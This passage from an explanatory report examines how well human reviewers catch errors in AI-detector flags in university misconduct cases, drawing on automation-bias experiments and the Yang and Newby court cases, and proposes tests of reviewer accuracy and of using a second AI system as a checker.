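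Other failures come from how the institution organises the work. Each leaves traces in the records, though most of these traces can also have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | What the records show | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers defer to the software | They overturn far fewer flags than are known to be wrong, and their written reasons repeat the score | The flags in this group are more reliable than average |
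| Too little time | Decisions a minute or two apart, with attachments unopened | The students admitted the violation |
| No evidence beyond the score | The file holds only the detector's report, and nobody asked for drafts | The student had no drafts |
| No power to overturn | Reviewers note doubts but the flag stands, or a manager refuses most overrides | The manager had evidence the reviewer lacked |
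| The first decision-maker hears the appeal | The same name on both decisions | None, if the rules promise a real appeal |

An office can check for these traces only if it logs when a reviewer opened the file, which documents they read, and what they wanted to decide before anyone overruled them.

### Experiments on people who review scores

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict the risk of releasing defendants before trial, and showed some of them a software risk score. Even the participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone. In his later article, Green cites the experiment as evidence that people are poor at judging an algorithm's accuracy, usually override it in the wrong cases, and can show racial bias in how they use its advice.

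Such experiments can overstate or understate how well people would do in real review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, notes that participants in some well-known studies learned after each prediction whether they were right. Without this feedback, people were considerably less accurate. But participants saw the same few relevant facts about every case, so they had no chance to notice something unusual that the software had missed.

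Evidence from real courts is mixed too. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode software that recommended release, which led to more detention, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But *Man and machine* describes a study in which judges working alone made fewer errors, including fewer false positives, than the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool.

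Green used such evidence to criticise laws and guidance that rely on human oversight. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. An institution can satisfy the first kind by adding a person who signs off every decision. The second kind gives people discretion they tend to use badly, and none of the third kind defined "meaningful" precisely. He argues that these policies fail to help and also do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto junior staff.

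Green doesn't conclude that software should decide alone. He proposes requiring an agency to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable and that its planned form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. For a university, showing that oversight works would mean testing its reviewers on flagged essays before any student faces a penalty.

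*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as upholding or dismissing a flag, this shortfall was 0.27.

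The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, combining the two improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was right about bird photographs 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

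A reviewer who has only the flagged essay is in much the same position as someone looking for fake hotel reviews. The version history gives the reviewer evidence that the detector never received. Better evidence would probably help reviewers more than a more elaborate display, since neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference across the experiments. However, the results varied widely, and the experiments covered only tasks that researchers had chosen to study. A valuable reduction in the most harmful mistakes can also be missed when only average performance is measured.

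De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. The staff decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a tool that scores risk from 1 to 20. After the tool went into service in 2016, a fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into some of its calculations. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval.

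These workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. But a "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the tool should have produced, and most of the differences were small. The study is good evidence that informed staff can notice bad inputs, but weaker evidence that they can notice when software works as designed and still gives a wrong result, as when a detector flags a student's own plain prose.

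The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where the truth is knowable, and distrust of algorithms in predictions about the future. Finding out who wrote an essay is a diagnostic task, so an integrity office should worry more about reviewers trusting the detector too much than too little.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on whether software can teach people to be less overconfident. In it, 300 beginners estimated the probability that images showed blasts, immature white blood cells that can indicate cancer. They practised first with the correct answer shown after each image, then with predictions from a model that was right 94% of the time, and finally took a test without either. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were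 more cautious than its accuracy justified. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted label.

The first group's average calibration error, where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' errors hardly changed. Accuracy in classifying cells rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. People seem mainly to have learned from the cautious probabilities to be less certain in general, rather than to recognise difficult cells.

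The participants were tested without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught the model's mistakes. It is more relevant to training, because a new reviewer who spends weeks seeing scores of 100% may get little practice at expressing doubt. An office could therefore train reviewers on cases with more cautious scores, but in a real case file the score should match how reliable the flag is.

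### Two students in court

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, which also ended his legal right to stay in the United States. In August 2024, he took an eight-hour doctoral exam that banned AI tools. His graders thought the answers didn't resemble his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. They compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found nearly identical examples and phrasing. The federal case that followed, *Yang v. Neprash*, contrasts with Newby's. The details of Yang's hearing come from a law firm's summary, LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025).

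| | Newby | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence at first | A detector's score | The graders' comparison with earlier work and with ChatGPT |
| Student's evidence | The officer didn't consider two contrary detector results | Yang wrote a 35-page defence, presented evidence and questioned witnesses |
| Help for the student | No adviser of his choice | An advocate |
| First decision | One officer | A panel of five faculty members and students |
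| Appeal | The same officer | A vice provost |
| Court's ruling | Annulled the finding | Dismissed the claim |

Newby's professor had expected the integrity office to decide the case, but the office told Newby, in a notice that Marber quotes, that his professor had found him responsible. A reviewer can't exercise independent judgement while believing that someone else has already decided.

In October 2025, a federal judge held that Yang had received due process through detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence, and an appeal. The judge also dismissed with prejudice his claim that the decision was arbitrary, so he can't bring it again (Mealey's, *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case*, 2025). A state appeal court upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that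 Yang had objected to the admission of an AI-probability score, but that the panel based its finding on the graders' assessment, irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in his testimony, not on detector evidence.

The law firm Steptoe, which compares the two cases, advises universities to treat detectors as screening tools and to let students challenge their reliability. The University of Minnesota's *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* goes further, recommending no detector and telling instructors to talk to students about how they did the work.

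The two courts applied different tests because Minnesota, unlike Adelphi, is a public university and must meet constitutional standards. Neither court measured how often the university's reviewers get cases right. Yang's panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, but a unanimous vote doesn't show how often such graders are wrong.

At the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the comparison. The chair stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence" during hearings. That rule protects both sides from surprises, but it prevented a test that could have helped Yang. A better procedure would let both sides run the comparison before the hearing and include exam answers from students who certainly didn't use AI. If those answers also resembled ChatGPT's, the similarity would be much weaker evidence against Yang.

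### Testing the reviewers

A university can use four tests to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

1. *Record a judgement before showing the score.* The reviewer reads the file without the detector's report, writes down a provisional finding, then sees the score and makes a final one. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) used this order in a pretrial experiment, where people made their own prediction about each defendant before any advice appeared. If a reviewer clears an innocent student at first but upholds the flag after seeing "100%", the score caused the mistake. If the reviewer upholds it both times, the cause is more likely to be the evidence or the reviewer's skill. Some unflagged essays should go into the queue too, or the reviewer will know that the detector flagged every one.
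2. *Insert known errors.* Volunteers write essays under supervision in a program that saves their drafts. The university runs the detector on them and adds the ones it wrongly flags to the queue as ordinary cases. It should also add some known violations, so that reviewers can't do well by dismissing anything that looks like a test. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones.
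3. *Compare the override rate with the error rate.* The override rate is the share of flags that reviewers overturn, and the error rate here is the share of flags that are wrong. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of flags they overturn.
4. *Review a sample again, blind.* A second person examines some of the finished cases without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include upheld flags, because a student who doesn't appeal may otherwise never get a second look.

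Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 flags, of which 9% are wrong, and overturn ten. A thorough investigation later shows that they were right to overturn eight of them.

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Upheld | 82 | 908 | 990 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The reviewers caught only 8 of 90 errors, or 9%, and upheld the flags against 82 innocent students, though the office could truthfully report that 80% of its overrides were correct. Before the review, 91% of the flags were right. Among those the reviewers upheld, 91.7% were right, so 1,000 reviews raised the share by only 0.7 percentage points.

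The third test would have revealed the problem before anyone reopened a case. If o is the override rate and e the share of flags that are wrong, then

share of errors caught ≤ o / e.

With an override rate of 1% and an error rate of 9%, reviewers can have caught at most 11% of the errors, even if every override was right. However, the error rate may have been estimated from a different group of essays. If only 2% of these flags were wrong, the limit would be 50%.

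A high override rate doesn't show that review works either. A reviewer who overturned 90 flags at random would match the error rate exactly but catch only about eight errors and dismiss about 82 correct flags. Giving reviewers a quota of overrides therefore encourages arbitrary decisions. The office needs to know which flags they overturn as well as how many.

Inserted errors directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, if there are enough of them. If reviewers catch 5 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 3% and 22%, which is clearly too low. If they catch 40 of 50, it is probably between 66% and 90%. A small office may need a year or more to insert 50 cases. It should remove them from its records before anyone counts results or sends notices.

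A blind second review of 100 of the 990 upheld flags would include about eight wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong flags but also dismisses 10% of right ones would dismiss about 16 of the 100, and only about seven of those dismissals would be correct. A third person should therefore look for more evidence in each disputed case before anyone counts it as an error. If the third person confirms eight errors, the total among all 990 upheld flags is probably between about 35 and 150.

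An office that gets such a result should reopen the upheld cases, starting with the most severe penalties, and suspend new penalties until review improves. The remedy depends on which test failed. If seeing the score changes reviewers' minds, they should judge each case before they see it. Reviewers who miss errors even without the score need more evidence, more time or better training. The office should also look for patterns among the wrong flags. If many involve lab reports, for example, it should stop using the detector on lab reports.

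### Whether a second AI system can review the first

A language model can read an essay's whole version history in seconds, so a university could have one check every flag. It would also be easy to improve on reviewers who catch 8 errors in 90. The main danger is that the model makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

Bauer models this problem for AI-produced work that another AI system checks. Let θ be the chance of establishing an error when the two systems share nothing, κ the share of errors that AI systems have in common, and ξ how heavily both draw on the same underlying model, from 0 to 1. The chance of establishing an error is then

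θ(1 − ξκ).

If θ is 80% and the systems share half of all errors, the chance falls from 80% for unrelated systems to 40% for systems built on the same model. These values are invented, and a university has to measure how much the errors actually overlap on its own cases.

To do so, it can run the second system on human-written essays that the first has wrongly flagged. Suppose the second system flags only 2% of all human-written essays. If its errors were independent of the first system's, it would clear about 88 of the 90 wrong flags in the example. But if it flags 60% of those 90 essays, it clears only 36. A vendor that advertised the 2% rate would badly mislead people about how well its product works as a reviewer.

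Bauer cites Jo and colleagues, who caution that whether two systems agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected. Two detectors might both flag an essay because they share a model, or because its prose is so plain that almost any detector would flag it. The cause matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, but the 60% matters to the student whatever the cause.

To be independent, the second system should therefore have a different underlying model and different training data, not just a different brand name. It should work from evidence that the first system didn't have, such as the drafts, and shouldn't see the first system's score or verdict. Someone other than the vendor should test it on known errors, as they would a human reviewer. The second system also shouldn't decide what an unclear rule means.

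Even a second system that passes these tests is safer as an addition to human review than as a replacement, and it can't meet a requirement that a person decide. Suppose it clears 36 of the 90 wrong flags and 91 of the 910 correct ones. Dismissing all 127 flags would let off 91 students who broke the rule, so a person should examine those flags first. The two systems would still agree on the other 54 wrong flags, and a reviewer who knew they agreed would find those flags even harder to doubt. Reviewers should therefore record their own judgement before they see either system's answer.
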